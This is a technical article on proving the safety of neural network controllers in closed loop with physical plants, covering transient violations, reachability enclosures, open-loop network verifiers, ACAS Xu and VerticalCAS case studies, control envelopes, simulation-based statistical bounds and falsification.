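# Safety verification of neural network control systems from their transient trajectories

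## The closed loop, its transient and what safety means

A neural network control system consists of a physical process, which control engineers call the plant, and a neural network that controls it. The plant may be a car following another car, an aircraft, or a heated room, and differential equations describe how its state (positions, speeds, temperatures) changes with time. The network reads the state and computes an input for the plant, such as an acceleration, a turn rate, or whether the heater is on. That input changes the state, the network reads the new state, and the loop repeats. Verifying the system's safety means proving, for a mathematical model of the whole loop, that the state never enters a region the designers have ruled out, such as the states in which two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other.

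Aviation standards break the requirements on a system down into a complete specification for each component, and engineers then check each component against its own, as Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. A neural network usually has no such specification. Its intended behaviour is defined only by example data, which fix the right answer at some inputs and leave the rest open. The proof therefore has to be about the behaviour of the whole loop. A small research field works on this problem and holds an annual friendly competition between verification tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's eighth round, which had four tools and 12 benchmark loops.

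### One cycle of the loop

The network does not watch the plant without pause. A clock divides time into control periods of equal length δ, and every period runs the same way. At its start a sensor reads the state x. The network computes an input u = N(x), where N is the function that its layers add up to. The controller holds u at that value until the period ends (the textbook name is a zero-order hold), and in the meantime the plant follows the differential equation

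dx/dt = f(x, u)

with x moving and u fixed. Then comes the next reading.

In the benchmarks of Sasaki and colleagues, the control period is 0.1 seconds for a cruise controller, 0.2 seconds for a simple car model and 1 second for one of the controllers of a cart on a spring. The length of this period can affect safety. Jiang (2023) simulated a thermostat under neural control in *Verifying AI-Controlled Hybrid Systems*, a master's thesis at RWTH Aachen. With a period of 0.1 time units, the sampled runs stayed within the temperature limits, but with a period of 0.5, the feedback came too late to keep the room safe.

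Papers vary the details of the cycle. Clavière and colleagues account for computation time, so the input computed from one reading acts on the plant only in the following period. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023), the network reads a measurement y = h(x), with y = x as the simple case. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) also covers the limit as δ shrinks to zero, where the hold disappears and the feedback becomes continuous.

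Many of these networks are ReLU networks. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant to get a number z, and outputs max(0, z). Clavière and colleagues give an example with inputs 1 and 2. The first hidden neuron has weights −1 and 4 and constant 5, so it outputs −1 + 8 + 5 = 12. The second has weights 3 and −8 and constant 6, so its z is −7 and it outputs 0. The output layer does not replace negative values with zero, so it returns −0.5 × 12 + 1 × 0 + 2 = −4. As long as no hidden neuron's z changes sign, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs plus a constant. Verification is difficult because each neuron can be on (z positive) or off, and a set of states may contain many combinations of the two.

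A hybrid system is one that both flows, meaning it changes continuously, and jumps. A thermostat is the standard example. In Jiang's version, the room temperature x follows dx/dt = K(ρ − x) when the heater is on and dx/dt = −Kx when it is off, where K depends on the room and ρ on the heater's power. The temperature flows, and the mode jumps from on to off at 22 °C and back at 18 °C. Jiang replaces this switching rule with a small ReLU network that takes the temperature and current mode as inputs and outputs one of two heating terms, 0 or 15. Any loop with a sampled controller is also hybrid, because x changes smoothly while u jumps at the sampling times.

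### Trajectories and the transient

A trajectory is the path x(t) that the plant's state takes from one initial state. If f is continuous in u and has a bounded slope in x, each initial state has exactly one trajectory. Clavière and colleagues prove this one period at a time. Within a period u is fixed, so a standard theorem on differential equations gives a single solution, and the next period starts where that solution ends. The trajectory is therefore continuous, although it can have a kink where u changes.

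The transient is the part of a trajectory before the state settles into its long-run behaviour, whether that is a resting point or a steady cycle. Classical control theory pays a great deal of attention to whether a loop settles at all, and it is tempting to think that a loop which always settles at a harmless point must be safe. A loop with two state variables is enough to refute this. Take

dx1/dt = −x1 + 10 x2, dx2/dt = u, u = −2 x2,

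with the feedback continuous, to keep the algebra short. The controller is a genuine ReLU network, because two neurons compute it exactly: u = 2 max(0, −x2) − 2 max(0, x2). Every solution of these equations is a mixture of e^(−t) and e^(−2t), so the state goes to zero from wherever it starts. By the usual test of stability the loop passes without reservation.

Now start it at x1 = 0, x2 = 1. Then x2(t) = e^(−2t), and

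x1(t) = 10 (e^(−t) − e^(−2t)).

At t = 5 this is about 0.07 and still falling. But early on, x2 feeds into x1 with a factor of ten, faster than x1 can decay, and x1 climbs to a peak of 2.5 at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the plant breaks when x1 exceeds 2, it will break in this run, because x1 is above that limit from about t = 0.32 to t = 1.29. The violation occurs entirely during the transient, so it can't be detected from where the state ends up.

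Jiang describes the task as judging safety by "examining the transient behavior" of the trajectories. Most authors instead speak of bounded-time or finite-horizon reachability, where the horizon, T, is the length of time over which the trajectories are examined. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020) uses the phrase "over a given finite time horizon", *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* uses "some bounded amount of time", and Shen and Chou (2026) use "finite horizons" in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*. In practice the two descriptions are equivalent, because Jiang's algorithm also runs to a fixed horizon and doesn't need to detect when the transient ends. The user has to choose T long enough to contain the transient.

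### Safety for every initial state and every moment

One trajectory is one case. A designer rarely knows the initial state exactly, so the question concerns a whole set of initial states, X0, and a set B of unsafe ones. Bounded-time safety is the statement

for every x(0) in X0 and every t in [0, T]: x(t) is not in B.

The reachable set R(t) consists of all states the loop can be in at time t, starting from any initial state in X0. The reach tube is the union of these sets over a time interval. Authors who compute it in segments call it a flowpipe. The loop is safe up to T exactly when the reach tube over [0, T] does not intersect the set B.

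In the aircraft example of Clavière and colleagues, the controller is an experimental neural version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, and it picks one of five turn rates every second. X0 contains the encounters in which another aircraft has just come within sensor range, 8,000 feet away, on any course that takes it closer. B contains every state in which the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart, and T is 20 seconds. For the cart on a spring, Sasaki and colleagues require all four state variables to stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds, starting from any state in a small box. A proof of this property does not cover what happens after those 20 seconds.

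Requirements of this kind can be written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that vary over time, which Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. The operator □[a,b] means "always between times a and b", so the limit in the two-variable example becomes □[0,T] (x1 ≤ 2). The logic can also give a trajectory a number that measures how far it meets or breaks the condition. For the trajectory from (0, 1), that number is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, the worst margin along the trajectory.

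Safety has to be checked at every t because a violation can occur between sampled instants. In the two-variable loop, x1 is 0, 1.73 and 0.47 at t = 0, 1.5 and 3. All three values are under 2, but the violation occurs between the first two. In the aircraft example, one aircraft flies at 700 feet per second and the other at 600, so head-on they close 1,300 feet between two readings of the controller. The forbidden circle is only 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through all of it between samples. Clavière and colleagues called an earlier analysis of the same system not totally sound because it evaluated the reachable states only at discrete instants.

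Some of the newest work nonetheless poses the problem in discrete time. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) define the next state as the present one plus the rate of change times a time step (Euler's method), and they allow for a bounded disturbance. Their first condition requires trajectories to avoid unsafe states at the steps 0 to T, and their second requires every trajectory to reach a goal set. The second is separate from safety, since a loop can stay safe without reaching the goal. A proof of the first applies to the discrete model, which only approximates the original plant. With a step of 0.1, Euler's method puts the peak of the two-variable example at 2.69, while the true value is 2.5. The error is on the cautious side here, but the method does not guarantee that, so a claim about a plant in continuous time needs a separate bound on the difference.

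### What an enclosure proves

In general, nobody can compute the reach tube exactly. For plants with nonlinear dynamics, Clavière and colleagues note that the safety question is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Verification tools therefore compute an enclosure, or over-approximation, which is guaranteed to contain the true reachable set, though it usually contains other states too. If the enclosure of the whole tube misses B, the model is safe, because every reachable state lies inside the enclosure. If the enclosure overlaps B, the check is inconclusive, because the trajectories may never visit the states in the overlap.

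The same two equations show both outcomes. Suppose x1 starts at 0 and x2 starts anywhere between 0 and 0.6. Because the equations are linear, the highest peak of x1 is 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5, so the loop respects the limit of 2. A crude enclosure ignores the fact that x2 shrinks and uses only the fact that it stays between 0 and 0.6. Then x1 can grow no faster than dx1/dt = −x1 + 6 permits, which gives x1 ≤ 6 (1 − e^(−t)). This bound is correct but does not prove safety, because it passes 2 at t ≈ 0.41 and approaches 6. If x2 may start as high as 0.9, the crude bound also passes 2, but this time the loop really is unsafe, with a peak of 2.25. The two enclosures alone are therefore not enough to distinguish the safe loop from the unsafe one. If x2 starts no higher than 0.15, the crude bound never exceeds 1.5, which proves that the loop is safe even though the enclosure ignores how x2 shrinks.

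A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe model safe. A correct enclosure guarantees soundness, but it does not always settle whether the model is safe. Jiang's introduction correctly states that the inference is valid in one direction only. A later theorem in the thesis states that the system is safe "iff" (if and only if) the enclosure misses the unsafe states. The "only if" half is too strong, because a safe system's enclosure can include unsafe states that the system never reaches, unless the enclosure is exact where it matters.

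The difference matters in one of the thesis's examples. With a control period of 0.1 and initial temperatures between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, the sampled runs of the neural thermostat all stay within the limits, but the enclosure dips below the lower limit between times 0.8 and 1.4. Jiang attributes this to the network's being able only to switch the heater on or off. When it would choose "on" for some temperatures in the current set and "off" for others, the algorithm carries the full set forward under both modes, including combinations of temperature and mode that no real run would produce. This explanation is plausible, but a trajectory that nobody sampled might also dip below the limit. Settling the question would take either a tighter enclosure that stays within the limits or an actual run that gets too cold.

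## What a check of the network alone can show

Once training ends, the controller is a fixed function, and engineers can prove things about that function without modelling a plant at all. This is open-loop verification. An engineer picks a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and a verifier tries to prove that

for every x in X: N(x) is in Y.

X normally contains infinitely many inputs, so testing them one by one cannot prove the statement. The verifier instead searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If it proves that none exists, the statement holds.

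The small ReLU network described earlier, which returns −4 for the inputs 1 and 2, illustrates such a proof. If the first input ranges from 0.9 to 1.1 and the second from 1.9 to 2.1, the first hidden neuron's z lies between 11.5 and 12.5, so that neuron is always on. The second neuron's z lies between −8.1 and −5.9, so it is always off. The output therefore lies between −4.25 and −3.75 throughout these ranges. If both inputs instead range from 0 to 2, the second neuron's z can take any value from −10 to 12, and the verifier may have to treat "on" and "off" as separate cases. With n neurons that could be either on or off, there can be 2^n cases. The general problem is NP-complete, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

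### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

The best-known test case is the aviation system ACAS Xu. The original version looks up turn advisories in tables that take more than 2 gigabytes, which Clavière and colleagues describe as too large for older avionics. The neural version replaces the tables with 45 ReLU networks that need about 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five choices) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has 300 hidden neurons in six layers.

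Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). A blog post on that work, *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* (2017), describes one of the properties, that the network outputs "strong right" if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, cite another, which requires the network to command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft.

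Reluplex translates the network and the negation of the property into linear constraints, plus one condition per neuron requiring its output to equal max(0, its input). It builds on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear constraints. The solver starts with values that may violate some of the neuron conditions and corrects them as it goes. If the corrections do not settle whether a counterexample exists, it picks a neuron and treats the "on" and "off" cases separately. When every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property holds. Often few splits are needed, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the approach to convolutional networks, attributes the method's practical speed to this. In 2017 Reluplex could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods.

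Neural network verification has since become a field with its own annual contest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on the sixth round, and *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced a seventh for July 2026. Verifiers can now handle larger networks, but how large depends on the property being checked. According to Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), some can handle networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs when proving local robustness, meaning that small changes to one given input do not change the answer. Each of these proofs covers a tiny part of the input space. For properties over the whole input space, they report that contemporary work handles about 100 ReLUs and that their own largest network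 has 270.

### What such a proof leaves open

The control loop may still be unsafe even after a verifier has proved every property of the network that the engineers could think of, and a larger or faster verifier would not change that.

Nobody chooses the network's inputs after the first one, because they depend on its earlier outputs. A property proved on a set X of inputs may not hold once the state has left X. If X is made large enough to contain every conceivable state, the network may fail the property at inputs that never occur in the loop. Finding out which inputs do occur requires computing the reachable set, which requires a model of the plant.

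Small errors are another difficulty, because the loop can either correct them or let them build up. In the two-variable example, dx1/dt = −x1 + 10 x2, dx2/dt = u and the limit is x1 ≤ 2. Suppose a verifier has proved that a network's output never differs from the intended −2 x2 by more than 0.5. A network that always outputs 0.5 too much satisfies this bound. If both variables start at zero, x1 follows 2.5 (1 − e^(−t))² and crosses the limit at t ≈ 2.25. Another network satisfies the same bound but makes no error at x2 = 0, and elsewhere errs only in the direction that pushes x2 back towards zero. With this network, the loop stays at rest if it starts at zero, and if x2 starts anywhere between 0 and 0.6 with x1 at 0, x1 never exceeds 1.5. The verifier's proof is correct for both networks.

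The same command can also be safe in one state and fatal in another. Suppose a car is closing on the car ahead at 10 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s², and its controller picks a new acceleration once a second. If the controller accelerates at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by 11 metres over the next second and the closing speed rises to 12 m/s. Braking then takes another 12² / (2 × 5) = 14.4 metres, for a total of 25.4 metres. The car can therefore avoid a crash if the gap was 30 metres at the start, but not if it was 20. A limit on the acceleration alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

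A condition that relates the acceleration to the gap could separate them, but the engineers don't know enough to write it. It's easy to agree that an aircraft should turn when another is flying straight at it, but much harder to specify the right advisory for an intruder that is crossing slowly from behind while the aircraft is already turning left. Even the head-on property doesn't guarantee safety in the head-on case, because it requires a turn at only one reading and the system may issue a different advisory a second later. As Bak and Tran point out, safety depends on how the aircraft responds to the turn commands, which a property of a single network execution doesn't describe.

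### VerticalCAS: the same networks, different verdicts

VerticalCAS is a collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Julian and Kochenderfer introduced it in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) as an open-source example, because some of the real ACAS X systems were not public. Sasaki and colleagues now use it as one of their benchmarks. It shows that a safety verdict can change even when the networks stay the same.

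The aircraft with the system is called the ownship, and an intruder flies towards it at constant altitude. Three quantities describe the encounter: h, the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship; v, the ownship's climb rate; and τ, the time until the two aircraft are no longer horizontally separated. There are nine possible advisories and nine ReLU networks, one for each previous advisory. Each network has five hidden layers of 20 neurons. Once a second, the network for the previous advisory takes h, v and τ as inputs and outputs a score for each of the nine advisories, and the highest score determines the new advisory.

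The pilot then chooses an acceleration from a short list, where g is 32.2 ft/s²:

| Advisory | Possible accelerations |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −g/8, 0, g/8 |
| Do not climb; descend at 1,500 or more | −g/3, −7g/24, −g/4 |
| Do not descend; climb at 1,500 or more | g/4, 7g/24, g/3 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 or 2,500 | −g/3 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 or 2,500 | g/3 |

The climb and descent rates are in feet per minute. (The competition report prints feet per second, but 1,500 feet per second is faster than sound.) If an advisory other than "clear of conflict" repeats and the ownship already complies with it, the acceleration is zero. With acceleration a, one step of the model is

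h(k+1) = h(k) − v(k) − a(k)/2, v(k+1) = v(k) + a(k),

and τ falls by 1. The intruder starts between 129 and 133 feet below the ownship, with τ = 25 and "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory. The ownship is descending at one of four rates. The property requires the vertical distance to exceed 100 feet at each of the next ten steps.

It should hold for every choice the pilot can make. Some tools cannot handle that choice efficiently, so the benchmark allows two simplifications: always take the middle acceleration, or always take the one that brings the ownship closest to the intruder. Two tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, ran both versions and agreed on every verdict:

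| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Worst-case acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | proved safe | proved safe |
| −22.5 | proved safe | violated |
| −25.5 | violated | violated |
| −28.5 | violated | violated |

A third tool, JuliaReach, ran only the middle version and got the same four results. No run took longer than half a second.

The same advice from the same networks can pass or fail depending on how hard the pilot accelerates. If the advice is to stop descending at once, and the pilot accelerates upwards at a constant a, the relative altitude after k seconds is h(0) − v(0) k − a k²/2. With an initial rate of −22.5 feet per second and the intruder 129 feet below, an acceleration of 7g/24 keeps the aircraft at least 102 feet apart, while g/4 lets the distance fall to 97.7 feet after three seconds.

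At −28.5, no network could have passed, given the plant and the initial states. Even if the intruder starts at the full 133 feet and the pilot accelerates from the first second at g/3, the largest value on the list, the distance is below 98 feet after two seconds. At −25.5, the same is true of starts near 129 feet.

Over the ten steps τ falls only to 15, so the aircraft are still apart horizontally, and a violation means only that they are too close vertically. A proof for one fixed way of choosing accelerations also covers less than the original property, which allows the pilot any choice at every step.

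### ACAS Xu with the aircraft included

Two studies have analysed the ACAS Xu networks in closed loop, one working forwards and the other backwards. Clavière and colleagues worked forwards from the initial states. They assumed that both aircraft fly at the same altitude, so only five of the 45 networks ever run, and they kept both speeds fixed. They divided the circle on which the intruder can appear into 629 arcs of 80 feet and the headings on each arc into 316 ranges, which gives 198,764 cells. For each cell they enclosed all trajectories until the intruder had left sensor range. In every control period, they used ReluVal, an open-loop verifier, to bound the network's scores over the current set of states, and then followed every advisory that might be selected. When they could not prove a cell safe, they split it into eight and tried again, up to twice.

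After about 12 days of computing, Clavière and colleagues had proved safety for 90.3% of the initial states and left the other 9.7% unresolved. The proved share was lowest, around 75%, where the intruder approaches from ahead on the left or right, compared with 85 to 100% elsewhere. They suggest using the map of unproved cells in flight to switch to a more robust controller when an encounter begins in one of them.

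Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They let the speeds vary (100 to 1,200 feet per second for the ownship, 0 to 1,200 for the intruder) and included encounters in which the aircraft are still closing vertically. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the system. They also changed the system slightly by rounding the state to a grid before passing it to the network. A set of states then produces only finitely many distinct network inputs, so they could run the network on each one instead of constructing a proof about its layers.

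Bak and Tran's algorithm divides the collision states into small sets. For each set, it computes exactly which states lead there in one second under a given advisory, and keeps those at which the network outputs that advisory. It repeats this step until no predecessors are left, in which case the set is unreachable, or until it finds a predecessor more than 60,760 feet away, where encounters begin. The coarsest grid gave 1,267,200 sets. Within a minute, the algorithm had found paths to a collision. When Bak and Tran replayed these paths without the rounding, the original networks also led to collisions.

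In one of these encounters, the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's line of flight when the system commands a turn back into the intruder's path. A rule requiring a turn under certain conditions would not have exposed this failure.

Since most of the early failures involved slow ownships, Bak and Tran next restricted the ownship to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They proved this range safe in 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cases. Between 950 and 1,000, the proof failed again, with a real collision at 964.1. They also found collisions when they restricted the intruder to low speeds and let the ownship fly at any speed. In one of these, the intruder flies at 390.1 feet per second and the aircraft collide after 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the angle to the intruder jumps from −π to π, which represent the same direction, and the advisory changes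 from "weak left" to "strong right". Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

The proof for fast ownships applies to the system with rounding and checks for collisions only once a second, so it can miss one between checks. Bak and Tran note that existing methods could extend the analysis to continuous time, but without that extension, the collisions they found are stronger evidence than their proof.

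The collisions do not contradict the results of Clavière and colleagues, whose encounters begin at 8,000 feet and at fixed speeds. Together, the two studies make it hard to defend the networks by citing their input-output properties. Research on ACAS Xu focused mainly on those properties for years, yet finding the collisions took less than a minute once the model included the aircraft.

### Conditions that come from the plant

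Open-loop verification may have failed only because it checked the wrong properties. If the right input-output condition could be derived from the physics, checking the network alone would be enough to verify safety. Julian and Kochenderfer cited work of this kind in 2019, and Teuber and colleagues have turned it into a general method called VerSAILLE.

It begins with a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state without choosing among them. The car example contains one. Let p be the gap, c the closing speed, B the strongest braking and T the longest time between two decisions. As long as the car is closing in, acceleration a is permitted if

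p > cT + aT²/2 + (c + aT)²/(2B).

The first two terms on the right are the distance lost before the next decision, and the last is the distance the car then needs to brake. With the earlier numbers, the right-hand side is 25.4 metres, so 30 metres was enough and 20 was not. Teuber and colleagues use the same type of envelope in their cruise-control example. It always permits full braking, and permits constant speed or other accelerations when the state satisfies further conditions.

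The next step is to prove that every controller that stays within the envelope is safe. Teuber and colleagues do this with the theorem prover KeYmaera X in differential dynamic logic, a formal logic for programs that contain differential equations. The proof uses an invariant set, which is a set of states that the plant never leaves while the controller stays within the envelope. In the car example, these are the states with p > c²/(2B), from which braking can still prevent a crash. The proof covers unlimited time because each decision keeps the car in this set, where the same reasoning applies to the next decision.

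An existing tool, ModelPlex, then converts the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the controller's action. This supplies the condition for the network:

for every state in the invariant set: the network's output satisfies the formula.

A verifier searches the invariant set for a state where the network's output violates the formula. Teuber and colleagues prove that if a sound verifier finds none, the control loop containing the network is safe for unlimited time. This answers the earlier objections. The condition covers every state that can occur, including any that the network's outputs lead to, and errors cannot build up to a crash because every action has to keep the state inside the set.

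Such conditions contain squares and products, as the inequality above does, and combine many cases with "and" and "or", but ordinary network verifiers accept only linear constraints in a fixed format. Teuber and colleagues built a second method, Mosaic, which encloses the curved constraints between linear ones and divides the input space into pieces so that the verifier examines each piece only once. For the VerticalCAS problem this produced about 19,000 queries, where a naive rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion. The linear approximation can raise false alarms, so Mosaic finds a region around each counterexample in which the ReLU network is linear, and an exact solver checks the original condition there. The method is therefore complete, meaning that it reports a violation only if one exists.

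The largest case study uses VerticalCAS networks with 270 ReLUs, bigger than those in the competition, and an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved safe. It covers intruders in level flight up to 8,000 feet above or below, with τ between 6 and 40 seconds, and leaves out "clear of conflict" advisories. Of the eight networks, the two that run after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, each in under half an hour. The "do not climb" network passed only because of Mosaic's exact check. The other six failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions each. In one example, the network follows an order to climb with an order to descend, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. When the intruder was climbing or descending, a less thorough search also found counterexamples for the two networks that had passed.

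In the cruise-control study, the method took 47 to 300 seconds to verify a network or list all its violations. In a third study, the controller steered a Zeppelin in the wind. It performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of the input space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

A pass in these studies is stronger evidence of safety than a failure is of danger. An envelope describes only one way of staying safe, so a network that violates it may still avoid a collision, and the violation may occur in a state that the closed loop never reaches. The VerticalCAS example above is convincing because Teuber and colleagues followed it through to the near collision.

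The reply succeeds, but only if we drop the claim that the network can be judged alone. The verifier never simulates the car or the aircraft because someone has already described how they move. The braking strength B and the decision interval T are part of the inequality, so the old proof no longer applies if the brakes weaken or the interval lengthens. Teuber and colleagues state that open-loop analysis alone cannot justify the safety of a loop, and they rely on envelopes from the control literature or from tools that generate them. The method cannot be used without such an envelope. However, one envelope can serve many networks, so a retrained controller needs only a new network check. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, 2025) extends the unlimited-time guarantee to bounded perturbations and to networks that run in fixed-point arithmetic, which cheap onboard processors use.

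The same reduction is possible for networks that replace model predictive control, a method that repeatedly plans a short stretch of future inputs and applies the first. Such a controller usually has the upcoming reference trajectory in advance, for instance the curve of the road ahead. An offline analysis can treat this trajectory as disturbances known in advance and compute a controlled invariant set, a set of states in which suitable inputs can keep the plant. The network then has to satisfy input-output constraints that keep the state in the set, and an ordinary network verifier can look for violations. The analysis found counterexamples within minutes for all three neural lane-keeping controllers it was applied to. A network can match the predictive controller in normal driving and still have such counterexamples.

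Advance notice of disturbances also makes the check less conservative. *On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (2021) compares two supervisors that correct a car's steering. The supervisor whose safe set ignored the road ahead let the car leave its lane at the second time step, while the one with a five-step preview kept it in the lane for the whole simulation. A set computed without preview has to allow for any disturbance at any moment, so it excludes states from which a controller with preview of the curve would keep the car safe. Adding the preview therefore reduced the number of false alarms in the lane-keeping study.

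## What simulated trajectories can show

The simplest way to include the plant in the analysis is to simulate the loop. An engineer picks an initial state, and a computer solves the plant's differential equation one control period at a time, evaluating the network at each reading, to produce one trajectory. Simulation works for any loop that a computer can step forward, including one whose plant exists only as executable code, although a single run of some industrial models takes hours.

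Bounded-time safety is a claim about every initial state in X0. A single run that enters the unsafe set B disproves it, but a run that stays out of B shows safety only for the state it started from. In the two-variable loop, where x1 must not exceed 2, a run from x1 = 0 and x2 = s peaks at 2.5s, and s can range from 0 to 0.81. Nine runs from s = 0, 0.1, ..., 0.8 all respect the limit, with the last peaking at exactly 2, but a run from s = 0.81 peaks at 2.025. We can find this violation from the formula for the peak. With a trained network there is usually no such formula, and the network may output a very different control input at states between two safe starting points.

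Sasaki and colleagues report that simulations of two of the competition's benchmarks, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft, looked correct, but JuliaReach was not precise enough to prove that either met its requirement. CORA and CROWN-Reach did prove it for the quadrotor. No tool has proved the spacecraft's requirement or found a run that violates it, so despite the safe-looking simulations, it is still unknown whether the spacecraft always meets the requirement.

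### Making a violation certain

Even a simulated violation may not be real, because a simulator only approximates the true trajectory. It replaces continuous motion with small steps, and each step adds some error. In the two-variable loop, if x2 starts at 0.78, Euler's method with a step of 0.1 gives a peak of 2.10, which violates the limit, although the true peak is a safe 1.95. Smaller steps and better methods reduce the error, but an ordinary simulator doesn't guarantee a bound on what remains.

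A validated simulation computes, at each time, a set that is certain to contain the true state, using the same techniques that enclose whole sets of trajectories. Because the simulation starts from a single state, this set only has to account for numerical error and usually stays small. If the whole set lies inside the unsafe set B at some moment, the true trajectory is in B too, and the violation is certain. Suppose x1 must not exceed 2. If its computed range at the peak is 1.9 to 2.2, the run is inconclusive, and the engineer has to repeat it with higher precision. A range of 2.2 to 2.3 would prove a violation.

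CORA starts by simulating random runs. If one violates the requirement, CORA repeats it with reachability analysis because, as its developers put it, "simulations are not sound". JuliaReach picks an initial state and encloses its trajectory directly. Both tools refuted two of the benchmark controllers this way.

One of these controllers flies a simple model of an airplane with 12 state variables. Its three velocity components and its roll, pitch and yaw angles may each start anywhere between 0 and 1, and the other six variables start at zero. For two seconds, the sideways position and the three angles must stay between −1 and 1. A JuliaReach run with all six nonzero variables starting at 1 took 2 seconds and showed that the sideways position leaves this range within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds. According to the model's equations, the airplane initially drifts sideways at about 1.27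 units per second from this state. It must average at least 1.43 to cover one unit in 0.7 seconds, so the drift gets faster while the controller is running.

The other controller, labeled "more robust" in the benchmark, balances a double pendulum. The pendulum's two angles and two angular velocities each start between 1.0 and 1.3, and all four must stay between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. CROWN-Reach found a failing simulation from the corner state (1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3). JuliaReach started from the same corner and confirmed a violation within eighteen control periods, or 0.36 seconds of simulated time. The computation took 0.4 seconds. This violation does not show that the controller is worse than the "less robust" one, which has to meet looser limits.

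Both failures begin at the corner of X0 where every variable has its largest value. Random sampling rarely picks points near this corner. With six variables, a uniform sample falls in the top tenth of all six ranges about once in a million tries, so it makes sense to test the corners separately.

A violation in simulation also shows only that the simulated model violates the requirement. The competition's fourth tool, immrax, assumes continuous feedback instead of holding the control input constant between readings. In its simulation of the single-pendulum benchmark from the upper corner of X0, the angle did not reach the required range in time. The three other tools modeled the 0.05-second hold and proved that the same controller meets the requirement.

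### What many safe runs support

A large number of safe runs does support a claim about how often failures occur. Suppose each run draws its initial state and disturbances at random from a fixed distribution D, and let p be the probability that such a run violates safety. The probability that N independent runs are all safe is (1 − p)^N, which falls as p rises. To find the largest p that is still plausible after N safe runs, choose a small probability β and solve

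(1 − p)^N = β, which gives p = 1 − β^(1/N) ≈ ln(1/β)/N.

For N = 10,000 and β = 0.01, p is about 0.00046, or 1 in 2,170. If the true failure probability were higher, 10,000 runs without a failure would have less than a 1% chance of happening. An engineer who sees no failures in those runs can therefore state with 99% confidence that the true failure probability is at most 0.00046.

The number of state variables does not appear in the formula, so 10,000 runs give the same bound for a pendulum as for a power grid. But bringing the bound down to one in a billion takes about 4.6 billion safe runs.

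An upper bound on p also allows for real failures. Suppose x2 in the two-variable loop starts anywhere between 0 and 0.8001 with equal probability. Every start above 0.8, or about one in 8,000, violates the limit. There is a 29% chance that 10,000 random runs are all safe. The engineer would then correctly report that p is at most 0.00046, even though the loop is unsafe.

*Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) uses a refined version of this argument for networks that imitate nonlinear model predictive control. It counts a run as safe only if the trajectory reaches a target set in time and the network's inputs stay within a prescribed error of the optimal ones along the way. Under the paper's other conditions, inputs that close to the optimum keep the loop stable and within its constraints. The paper bounds the probability of a safe run with an inequality that uses both the share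 of safe runs and the variance of the results. A well-fitted network produces nearly identical results, so the variance is small and the bound is less conservative.

*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) predicts how a single future run will score. Each test run gets a score, and a low score means that the run met the requirement comfortably. With 999 test runs, the next run will score no higher than the 990th lowest of them with probability at least 99%. The argument uses only the ranking of the scores, so it doesn't require knowing their distribution. But the new run has to come from the same distribution as the test runs, or there is no reason to expect it to rank among them in the same way.

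All such results require independent runs and a test distribution D that matches actual use, including the disturbances. An engineer who retrains the controller after a failure needs a new set of runs. A moderate mismatch between D and actual use is tolerable if its size is known. For example, if no region of starting states and disturbances is more than ten times as likely in use as in testing, the failure probability in use is at most ten times the bound.

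The bound of 0.00046 holds for random starts, but not when an attacker can choose the initial state or the disturbances. In the two-variable loop, an attacker could start x2 at 0.8001 every time, and every run would fail.

### Searching for the run that fails

Engineers can search, as an attacker would, for a trajectory that violates the requirement. This search is called falsification, and it normally uses the signed margin from signal temporal logic, which the literature calls robustness. The search simulates a run, computes its worst margin, changes the initial state or the inputs, and keeps the changes that lower the margin. A negative margin means the run violates the requirement. In the two-variable loop the margin is 2 − 2.5s, so a search that starts at s = 0.5 soon moves to larger values of s.

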